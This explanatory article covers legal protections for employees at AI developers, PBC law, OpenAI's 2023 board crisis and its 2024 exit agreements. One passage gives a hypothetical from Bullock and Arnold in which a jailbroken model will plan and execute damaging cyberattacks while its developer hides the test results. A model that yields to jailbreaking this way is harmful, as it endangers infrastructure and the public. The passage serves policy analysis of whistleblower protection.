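# Employee dissent, whistleblowing and public benefit structures at AI developers

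## What insiders may say, and what legal forms AI developers take

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. At the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, a report might concern ordinary fraud or a model that could help someone build a weapon. Staff usually learn of such problems first, and Bullock and Arnold (2025) write in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones with the expertise to identify its risks. Governments have other ways of finding out, such as audits and safety tests before release, but as of mid-2025 the United States had made few of them compulsory.

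Employment and contract law determine what insiders may say when they object and what consequences they can face for saying it. Company law determines whose interests the directors must serve, and so whether the company's leaders have a legal reason to listen. The laws of California and Delaware come up often because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in California and several are incorporated in Delaware.

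### The employment contract

Most private-sector jobs in the United States are "at will", meaning that either the employer or the employee may end the job at any time, with or without a good reason. But the law forbids some dismissals, such as those based on race or sex, or in retaliation for a report that a statute protects. Judges have also created an exception for dismissals that violate "public policy". Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, count 44 states with this exception.

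That exception offers limited protection. Courts have required the employee to point to a specific statute that the employer violated, according to Wilson and colleagues. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* adds that even an employee with a lawyer will often struggle to predict whether a court will apply the exception. This makes it of little help to a researcher who must decide now whether to report a concern, since a court may not settle the question until years later. Because employment is at will, a dismissed researcher must first show that the report led to the dismissal and that some law protects the report, while the company does not have to show that the researcher was wrong about the model.

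On top of this default come the clauses that staff sign. A non-disclosure agreement forbids them to reveal confidential information, which at an AI developer covers nearly everything a safety researcher sees: test results, training methods, internal messages. Trade secret law applies as well. A trade secret is information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret and that has economic value because it is secret, and a person who wrongfully discloses one risks a lawsuit or even a criminal charge. A non-disparagement agreement reaches further in one respect, since it forbids criticism even on the basis of public facts. A former employee who has signed one cannot safely call a published safety report inadequate, although anyone else who has read it can. (OpenAI's exit paperwork, until it became public in 2024, combined both kinds of clause and put vested equity at stake.)

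Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers. Bullock and Arnold argue that the threat of a lawsuit can silence people even where the lawsuit would fail. This seems right, because legal fees that are trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can ruin an individual. An agreement can have this effect even if the company has no wish to suppress warnings. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, such a company may still have its lawyers draft the broadest agreement they can as a precaution.

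Many American employers also ask new staff to agree in advance to arbitration, which sends any later dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. There is no jury, the hearing is normally private, and the documents do not become public record as court filings do. An arbitrator can still award compensation for an unlawful dismissal, but because the evidence stays private, other employees lose the chance to discover that a colleague had raised the same worry. Wilson and colleagues want Congress to make arbitration and confidentiality terms unenforceable where they would prevent a protected disclosure.

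Equity can also discourage staff from speaking out. AI developers pay their staff partly in equity, which cannot be sold on an exchange until the company lists its stock. Suppose an engineer receives a grant worth $4 million that vests, or becomes her own, in equal parts over four years. If she leaves after two, she forfeits the unvested $2 million. She keeps the vested $2 million on paper, but to sell it she typically needs a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff of an unlisted company can sell their shares. The company has a large say over when such sales happen and whether former staff may take part. An engineer who has just criticised her old employer in a newspaper therefore has reason to worry about being excluded from the next sale, even if nobody has threatened her and no clause mentions criticism. A stock market listing weakens this hold, because she can then sell without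 the company's help once any initial ban on sales ends. But someone whose savings depend on the company's valuation still has a strong reason to hope that her own concerns about it are mistaken.

### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower statutes limit employers' freedom to dismiss workers, but most cover only reports of illegal conduct. The Institute for Law & AI considers section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important of these statutes for AI developers. It protects workers only if they report a violation, but the violation can be of any federal, state or local law or regulation, and they can report it to a government agency or within the company.

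Bullock and Arnold describe a case in which a company may have broken no law. The company trains a model that beats its rivals. A routine safety test then finds that, with a bit of jailbreaking (prompting designed to get round a model's safeguards), the model will plan and execute cyberattacks that could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think outsiders can easily defeat, misrepresents the test results in public and goes ahead. An employee reports the true results, in confidence, to an appropriate government agency, and the company fires her. If a disaster followed, an imaginative prosecutor might stretch some broad criminal statute to cover the company's conduct. Until then, it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken a law, and the employee's claim is highly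 uncertain too.

The false public statements in this story suggest a way around the problem, and some OpenAI employees tried something like it in July 2024 with a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. The argument is that a company that breaks its public safety commitments has misled its investors, which is illegal. Wilson and colleagues point out that a company that never made any safety promises cannot mislead investors about them, so the staff of the least careful developer would have the least protection.

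The same gap appears in trade secret law. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who takes a regulator evidence of a danger that breaks no law may therefore have no remedy if she is fired, and may also face a trade secrets claim.

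There are good reasons to protect only reports of illegal conduct. A court can check such a report against a statute rather than relying only on the employee's opinion. Competent researchers disagree about how dangerous a given model is, and a law that protected every warning would also protect mistaken and malicious ones. Companies also have secrets worth protecting. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if the law covered all disclosures about frontier models, a competitor could obtain a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) by hiring the right person, and that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it.

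These arguments support controlling who receives a report and requiring that the danger be serious, but they are much weaker grounds for excluding lawful dangers altogether. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety, and New York's law also covers serious and specific risks to the public. California's SB 53 has since closed part of the gap for AI developers, but only for catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's example could well fall short of both thresholds.

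### Whom the directors serve

Directors run a company that belongs to other people, so the law imposes fiduciary duties on them. They must act with care and loyalty in the interests of those they serve, who in an ordinary business corporation are the stockholders. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), an introduction by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the traditional duty as maximising stockholder value. Courts allow honest and well-informed directors considerable latitude in deciding how to do this. A board that delays a risky product can usually defend the delay as good for the stock in the long run, but it has a harder time if it admits that the delay is good for the public and bad for the stock.

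A charity has no stockholders. Its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose, and the state attorney general can step in to protect that purpose. Under nonprofit control, a charity can appoint and remove the directors of a for-profit company, so people with a duty to the charitable purpose can replace those who run the business. OpenAI is the leading example among AI developers, and Fortune (2025) called it unique in having a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit's board. When OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, former employees and other charities petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) announced a statement of no objection to a revised plan after a review of more than a year. This arrangement is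 useful to a worried insider because a public official has the authority to object, and anyone may write to that official.

The public benefit corporation, or PBC, gives no official that role. Delaware created the form in 2013, and sections 361 to 368 of its General Corporation Law, the subchapter of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, set out the current rules. A PBC is a for-profit company whose certificate of incorporation, its founding charter, names one or more specific public benefits. Under section 365 the directors must run it in a manner that balances three things:

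- the stockholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of those whom the corporation's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit named in the certificate.

The subchapter does not rank or weight these interests. It also protects the directors' judgment by treating a decision as satisfying their duties if it is informed, if they have no personal interest in it, and if it is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that studies a troubling safety test and postpones the release will meet this standard, and a board that studies the same test and releases the model because a rival is about to overtake it very likely will too. The PBC form therefore mainly permits directors to put safety ahead of profit, and does little to compel those who don't want to. Directors who do so need not claim that this will be profitable, and a stockholder who sues them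 for it has a weak case.

The reporting duty is also light. Section 366 requires a PBC to send its stockholders a statement at least once every two years. It must give the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit and the interests of those affected, the standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has met the objectives. The board sets the objectives, adopts the standards and assesses the results. A company can use its certificate or bylaws to commit to publishing the statement, issuing it more often or using a third-party standard, but Delaware requires none of these. Section 366 gives members of the public, and employees without shares, no right to see the statement.

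If the directors ignore the balance, only stockholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares can sue. In a company listed on a national exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% and shares with a market value of $2 million. Open Casebook's *Public Benefit Corporations* notes that an ordinary derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues on the corporation's behalf, has no such minimum holding. In this respect, the public benefit is harder to enforce than an ordinary duty.

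The two thresholds are very different for companies as large as today's AI developers. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* described OpenAI's valuation as approaching $1 trillion in the spring of 2026. At an unlisted PBC worth that much, 2% is $20 billion of stock, so in practice the decision to sue rests with the founders and the largest investors. Once such a company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough, or 0.0002%, and some long-serving employees could meet that on their own. Unexercised options would not count, since the section counts only outstanding shares.

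A stockholder who clears the threshold must still overcome the protection for informed and disinterested decisions. Damages are also unlikely. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance does not, by that failure alone, act in bad faith or disloyally under the rules that let a company shield its directors from liability and cover their costs. People outside the company, such as the residents of a town harmed by a PBC's product, cannot sue for a failure to balance, because Section 365 requires directors to weigh their interests but creates no duty to them on account of those interests.

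### Giving up the status

A company can also stop being a PBC, and the Delaware subchapter requires no special vote for this. Older guides describe one, but the present section 363 deals only with mergers involving nonprofit corporations, and section 361 applies the general corporation law where the subchapter has no rule of its own. Under the general rule, the board proposes an amendment to the certificate and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it, unless the certificate requires more. The commitment so lasts as long as the people who control the board and the votes want it to. This is one reason to look at what a developer adds to the form, such as OpenAI's controlling nonprofit or the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

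xAI is the example that critics of the form cite. Musk founded it in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, whose law resembles Delaware's but is stricter on paper. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* call for a report every year where Delaware is content with one every two, and the report must use a third-party standard for assessing social and environmental performance. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* took this to mean that an outsider would assess the company annually. In fact an outside body supplies the yardstick, and the company's own board prepares the report.

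Nevada also makes the status harder to drop. The company must delete the statement that it is a benefit corporation from its articles, and the change needs at least two-thirds of the votes in every class of shareholder, including classes that normally have no vote. But the section does not require a reason or an official's consent, and in a closely held company a handful of people may hold two-thirds of the votes in each class.

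CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped its status as a public benefit corporation while Musk was fighting OpenAI over its restructuring. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) lists the report among its sources. The change reportedly dates from 2024, but that date rests on press accounts and is uncertain. If it is right, outsiders took months to notice, since Fortune still described xAI, along with Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation in May 2025.

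SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, later acquired xAI, and in May 2026 Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company, according to Mint's *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means*. A few weeks earlier, he had testified in his case against OpenAI that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and he agreed that xAI had that risk too. He was talking about for-profit companies in general, which include benefit corporations, so his testimony is not evidence that the change of status made xAI less safe. Nevada law would in any case have required xAI's directors only to consider the public's interests, and they could still have decided against them.

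### Where a worried employee can go

Wilson and colleagues distinguish three levels of disclosure: to the employer, to a government body and to the public. Someone inside an AI developer has more specific options to choose from, and their legal position differs for each.

An employee with a concern would most obviously tell a manager, who understands the work and may be able to fix the problem the same day. But the manager may also be responsible for the launch date and write the employee's next performance review. An internal channel, such as a hotline or a compliance office, takes the matter outside that relationship and usually leaves a record, although the people who run it still work for the company. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The quotation comes from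 an anonymous survey whose full results had yet to appear, so it is evidence that the fear exists but offers little evidence of how common it is. The law is weak against such consequences, because a dull assignment or a missed promotion is much harder to prove as retaliation than a dismissal.

The board can overrule the chief executive, and the company's legal form affects how directors may respond to a warning. Directors of a PBC may act on it for the public's benefit, and directors of a controlling charity have a duty to consider how it affects the charitable purpose. But sections 361 to 368 do not give employees a right to be heard by the directors or protect those who ask to be. That protection has to come from employment law or company policy.

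A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, and American law protects confidential reports of illegal conduct to a regulator better than any other kind of disclosure. Such reporting works well where an agency has a practised system for receiving tips. The SEC has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012, by Bullock and Arnold's count. Elsewhere it can be slow. A federal investigation into a retaliation complaint by John Barnett, who raised safety concerns at Boeing, took nearly four years. Another respondent in the survey knew of no government channel for AI concerns and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement.

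Colleagues can tell an employee whether a concern is sound, and they can add their names to it. Wilson and colleagues also draw this lesson from Boeing, where whistleblowers who did not know of one another each held one part of the story and the company could deal with them separately. Federal labour law protects many non-supervisory employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, but it is uncertain how far that protection covers concerns about a model's danger to outsiders. Sharing restricted information with a colleague without clearance can also breach company rules.

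Employees who go to the press can reach the largest audience but have the least legal protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives no immunity for disclosures to journalists, and the federal whistleblower bill of 2025 would not protect such disclosures either. One survey respondent still thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for an urgent and significant concern, but would prefer a more structured channel if one existed.

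Employees who resign can no longer be fired, and a well-known researcher's resignation may get attention that a memo would not. But they give up their unvested equity, access to the evidence and any further say in the decision. Confidentiality obligations normally continue after the job ends, so someone who resigns to speak freely still has to work out which facts the agreement covers.

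## The OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive in 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board announced that it had removed Sam Altman as chief executive, which it had the legal power to do. Four days later, after nearly all of the staff had threatened to leave, the board agreed to take him back.

The board had the power to dismiss Altman because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. OpenAI started as a charity in 2015 and restructured in 2019 to raise capital. In announcing Altman's removal, OpenAI (2023) still described the charity as the governing body for all its activities. The charity's board had six members. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The other three were independent directors who held no equity in it: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen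 Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board. The charity's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work, benefits all of humanity. A majority of four directors could replace Altman if they believed he stood in the way of that mission.

### The complaints that reached the board

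Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In sworn testimony in October 2025, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had waited for a board majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which eventually came about after a series of departures. The independent directors asked him for screenshots to support what he had told them, and he sent a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another.

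Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In a section of the memo on the internal safety board that reviewed new models before release, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on such a review. Another section dealt with what Sutskever called "subtle retaliation" against Murati for giving Altman critical feedback. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

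Sutskever and Murati were in effect whistleblowers, but the law gave them little protection. Telling two executives contradictory things is not usually illegal, so California's main whistleblower statute would probably not have covered most of what they reported.

The directors also complained that they had not known Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment vehicle, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund. Toner later claimed that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

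### Toner's paper

In October 2023, a month before the dismissal, the Georgetown research centre CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a policy paper co-written by Toner, who worked there. The paper is about costly signals, meaning statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it fails to follow through. Outsiders have little reason to believe a company that only promises to be careful, but more if it gives up revenue to do so.

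Toner and her co-authors applied this idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had published a system card, a document about a model's risks and testing, when it launched GPT-4. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similar product. The paper classed Anthropic's delay as an "installment cost", a sacrifice that the sender keeps making after the commitment, and argued that it had made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible. It judged the system card a weaker signal and linked the release of ChatGPT to hurried corner-cutting at other companies.

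Altman objected by email. Futurism, citing a New York Times report, reported that he told Toner the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis. Sutskever testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at least once supported asking her to leave the board.

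The dispute then shifted to honesty. Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the later trial for The Verge, noted testimony that Altman had told Sutskever another director wanted Toner to resign. That director denied having said so.

Whether a director may criticise the company in public depends partly on whom she serves. Toner's duty was to the charity's mission, and informing policymakers about how AI developers behave could plausibly serve it, even if this did some harm to OpenAI's reputation. But a director can vote and question management directly, so she has less need of a public platform than an employee does. Her colleagues may also speak less freely if they expect to read about the company's failings in her next paper. That worry would be more serious if Toner had revealed something confidential, but the system card and the timing of Claude's release were both public. Altman could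 fairly want advance warning because of the investigation, but it was a weak reason to remove her.

In practice, her freedom to publish depended on the board's votes. Altman, as chief executive, had no authority to discipline a director, but he could try to persuade the other directors to remove her. The board dismissed him before it had settled whether she would stay.

### From dismissal to reinstatement

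The four remaining directors voted to dismiss Altman on Thursday 16 November and announced the decision the next day. The only reason they gave was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which they said had hindered the board's work, and they gave no example. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman and said he would stay on as president, but he quit within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed reports that three more people left that day, including the director of research.

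On the Saturday or Sunday, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had made the first approach. He testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, but that the other directors were more supportive, Toner most of all. He said the talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner testified that making Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI was worth considering among a set of difficult options. The merger would have been hard to defend to employees who already doubted the board, because one director had praised Anthropic a month earlier.

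According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, OpenAI's executives gave the directors 30 minutes at one meeting to explain the dismissal or resign, or the executive team would quit. The executives also argued that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. This can be correct for a charity, since the purpose was never to keep a particular business alive, and Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree. But the directors had not shown that such circumstances existed, and they were talking to people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

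Murati, whom the board had chosen as chief executive, worked to bring Altman back, and on Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

The investors could not vote the directors out, but Microsoft could hire the people who made OpenAI valuable. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella testified that he had offered up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, and denied that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. Both statements may well be true, but an offer on that scale put the board under pressure whatever Nadella asked of it, because staff could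 leave for Microsoft.

More than 750 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless Altman returned, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. They made up nearly the whole workforce. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal a few days earlier.

On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats and D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Altman returned as chief executive but did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

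### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a committee to examine what had happened. In December it hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Both sides could find support in the summary of the findings that OpenAI published in March 2024.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board had accurately described its decision and its reasons, and had acted within its broad discretion. The directors had believed that removing Altman would ease management problems, and had not expected it to destabilise the company. But they had acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. WilmerHale found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances,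 or what the company had told investors, customers and business partners.

OpenAI did not release the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024). The public therefore has no list of the statements that the directors considered misleading, and no finding on whether Altman made them or whether they were false. WilmerHale's phrase about his conduct could describe a chief executive who had repeatedly misled his board or one who had only annoyed it.

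This gap mattered in 2024, when Toner said in an interview that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and in some cases lied to it outright. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* examines her claims one by one. In The Economist, Taylor and Summers rejected her account and cited the review. Marcus called their reply deeply misleading in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. Publishing the evidence, with witnesses' names removed where necessary, would have let outsiders judge the dispute.

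Taylor and Summers oversaw a review of whether the settlement that restored Altman was right, and they owed their seats to that settlement. This is relevant to the review but does not show that they were biased. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. When Taylor described the board as unanimous in its support for Altman, its members still included D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him.

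### What the witnesses said under oath

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed some of what the review had left private. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that a jury decided the case in OpenAI's favour in May 2026. The case concerned OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not settle whether the board was right about Altman.

The former directors kept to the reason they had given in 2023. Toner described a pattern of behaviour rather than a single cause, and Fortune (2026) reported that this pattern included Altman's "resistance of board oversight" as well as concerns about his honesty. McCauley described a culture of lying that had spread from Altman to others at the company. Shivon Zilis, another former director, recalled "extreme concern" on the board that management had released ChatGPT without telling it. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and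 is the mother of four of his children, which is a reason to treat her account with caution, but Toner had made much the same complaint.

Murati's evidence was the most damaging to Altman, but it was also the hardest for his critics to use because she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. She testified that he told different people opposite things, undermined her and created chaos, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reported her testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Even so, she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for dismissing him because she feared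 that the company would fall apart.

Murati's claim about the safety board closely resembles one in Sutskever's memo, for which he had relied on her. He had not spoken to the colleague whose opinion was in question, and he admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety review. Murati was describing a conversation of her own, so the allegation has better support now than it had when the board voted, though it is still one participant's account.

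Sutskever conceded that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo had named several possible witnesses, but he could not recall discussing interviews with the other directors. According to Field and Lopatto's notes, Toner testified that the directors had not looked at Altman's or Brockman's personnel files.

Altman conceded little when questioned about the accusations of dishonesty. He mostly asked the lawyer to point him to specific testimony or said that he was not aware of the accusations, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. California Insider reported that he described his dismissal as "an incredible betrayal". Several witnesses had something at stake. Murati and Sutskever now run their own AI companies, and Sutskever still held a financial interest in OpenAI and believed that OpenAI was probably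 paying his lawyers.

### Did the staff defeat a safety check?

Nonprofit control of OpenAI was supposed to let people without a financial stake overrule the business. Critics can point out that when the board tried to do so, employees with equity and an investor with $29 billion to offer forced it to give way. Three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal then lost their seats, as any later board will know.

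WilmerHale's finding that product safety did not motivate the dismissal weakens this reading less than it may seem to. A board that meets only occasionally depends on the chief executive to tell it what the company is doing. If he misleads the board, it cannot oversee safety or anything else, and Murati's testimony suggests that at least one alleged falsehood concerned a safety review. The directors did not need to think that a particular model was dangerous to conclude that they could no longer do their job.

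The employees knew none of this. The board had given them one sentence of explanation and would not expand on it, even to the executives who ran the company. It was sensible for employees to ask for reasons and to doubt a decision made without a proper inquiry. The directors may have stayed silent for an honourable reason, since they could hardly describe their best evidence, which Murati had given them in confidence, without exposing her as its source. The Verge (2026) reported Toner's testimony that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team about her own part in the decision.

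The employees' motives for signing are harder to establish. A tender offer was pending, and they would have lost the chance to sell their shares in it if the company collapsed, so they had a strong reason to want a quick settlement. But leaving for Microsoft would also have badly damaged the value of their OpenAI equity unless Microsoft made up the loss, so those with money at stake had reason to hope the threat would succeed without their having to carry it out. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own equity that weekend, and said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

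Social pressure probably added names. Once most colleagues had signed, anyone who refused could expect to be noticed, and to answer to Altman if he returned. There was no anonymous vote to show how many people signed for that reason. The letter is therefore poor evidence that the staff trusted Altman, given that two of the people who signed it had supplied the case against him, though it is good evidence that they wanted the company to survive.

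The board's failure to explain the dismissal accounts for the employees' revolt better than hostility to safety does. If the board had held an inquiry before the vote, and Murati had been prepared to stand behind her evidence, some of the staff might have stayed on the directors' side, although the tender offer and Microsoft's offer of jobs would have remained. Whatever the employees intended, their revolt left the nonprofit's control weaker in practice than on paper.

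## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter of 2024

In May 2024, six months after OpenAI's staff had forced Altman's return, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had run the company's superalignment team together, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike's first announcement was two words long, and former colleagues who might have explained the departures kept quiet. Piper (2024) gave a reason for their silence in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and warning them that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused.

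### What a departing employee signed

People who resigned from OpenAI received an exit letter and, if they held vested equity, a contract called a general release. Vox later published versions of this paperwork. In one letter, OpenAI (2024) told a departing employee to sign the release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". OpenAI gave its staff equity in the form of these units, which were stakes in a holding company.

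A release is a promise not to sue. Companies commonly buy one with severance, which is money the employee would not otherwise receive. An employee who signed this release would get no extra money and would only keep equity that had already vested.

The employee gave up claims over anything OpenAI had done up to the date of signing, whether or not the employee knew about it yet, including claims for retaliation and "whistleblowing (under federal or state law)". For example, if a manager had blocked a researcher's promotion because she complained about a rushed safety test, she gave up any claim over it by signing, unless it was one that the law does not allow anyone to waive. She could still sue over something OpenAI did to her later.

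The non-disparagement clause barred "disparaging" and "derogatory" statements to any third party if they were reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. It had no exception for true statements and no end date, which is why Piper described it as a ban for life. It also covered statements about people connected with OpenAI, including its directors, employees and investors. A former researcher who told an interviewer that Altman was unfit to run the company could have been in breach.

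Another clause required the employee to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". She could show them to her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, spouse or partner, parents and children, but she was liable if one of them repeated the terms to anyone else. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. The published clause mentions only the terms and the settlement amount, but anyone who admitted to having promised not to criticise OpenAI would be revealing a term. The public therefore could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing critical had no complaints or had promised not to voice them. People who had signed also could not warn colleagues who were thinking of leaving.

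Even after a former employee signed, OpenAI could take back the equity units and recover its legal costs if it proved a breach. Disputes went to private arbitration in San Francisco, and the loser normally had to pay the winner's legal fees. Someone who signed and then criticised the company three years later could lose any equity she had not yet sold, and perhaps have to repay some of the money from equity she had sold.

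### The deadline and the second threat

The exit letter gave people 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the release expired after seven. When one former employee asked for another week to study it, a company representative repeated the deadline. Another employee asked for two more weeks and received an email saying that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". A week is very little time to find an employment lawyer, let alone get advice on a contract that could affect most of someone's savings.

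Most people signed. One person did not, and hired a lawyer. OpenAI's new documents replaced the threat to cancel his units with a threat to exclude him from future tender offers unless he signed, which meant he might never be able to sell the units.

The threat to exclude people from tender offers was probably more effective than the threat to take back their vested equity. Taking back vested equity exposes a company to lawsuits, and Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to do it was "egregious and unusual". But a company has no general duty to hold a tender offer, and the holding company's incorporation documents gave it absolute discretion over who could take part. Excluding a critic also would not have broken a public promise never to cancel anyone's equity.

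The same documents let the company reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". This affected current employees, because a researcher who was dismissed after arguing with management could, under this wording, lose all her vested equity regardless of what she signed afterwards.

Companies have ordinary business reasons for some of this paperwork. They want to know that departing employees will not sue them later, and they need to protect their research. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) noted that non-disclosure agreements are standard at many technology companies, and that some employees objected to tying a ban on criticism to their shares. The release that departing staff signed also preserved the confidentiality agreement they had signed when they joined, so the non-disparagement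 clause added protection only against criticism that revealed no secrets.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mostly on forecasting how AI would develop. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and he did not sign the release. The clearest account of what he seemed likely to lose by not signing is *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports staff at AI developers. In a comment on the web forum LessWrong on 11 May, he wrote that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later estimated the equity's value at $1.7 million to $2 million.

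Those figures imply that the family was worth between $2 million and about $2.35 million in total. If Kokotajlo signed, they would keep all of it, but he could never criticise OpenAI without putting the unsold equity at risk. If he refused and OpenAI carried out its threat, they would have $300,000 to $350,000 left. He could also refuse and fight, but he would face legal fees and might be left with units he could not sell. Even if the chance of OpenAI carrying out its threat was only one in four, refusing meant an expected loss of about $500,000, at the upper estimate.

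In exchange for what he gave up by refusing the release, he was free to give his opinion of OpenAI and draw on public facts. He still could not reveal test results or internal discussions, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining remained in force. He wrote that he was not yet sure what he would want to say, so he might never have used this freedom.

Understandably, hardly anyone else refused to sign. A person who left OpenAI without strong worries would have gained almost nothing from refusing. Those who did have worries might have thought that one more critic using public information was unlikely to change much, and signing was normal. Without knowing what others had decided, each had to weigh a very large private loss against a small and uncertain public benefit. AIWI cites an estimate from a LessWrong post that more than 500 people may have signed, though nobody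 outside OpenAI can check it.

Kokotajlo does not seem to have lost the money, although Piper wrote on 17 May that he had had to surrender it. According to AIWI, OpenAI contacted him within three hours of her article's publication, and the company then said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. If that is accurate, the threat had worked for years without OpenAI carrying it out.

### What Altman and his executives knew

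Altman replied on X the day after the article appeared. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for the delay.

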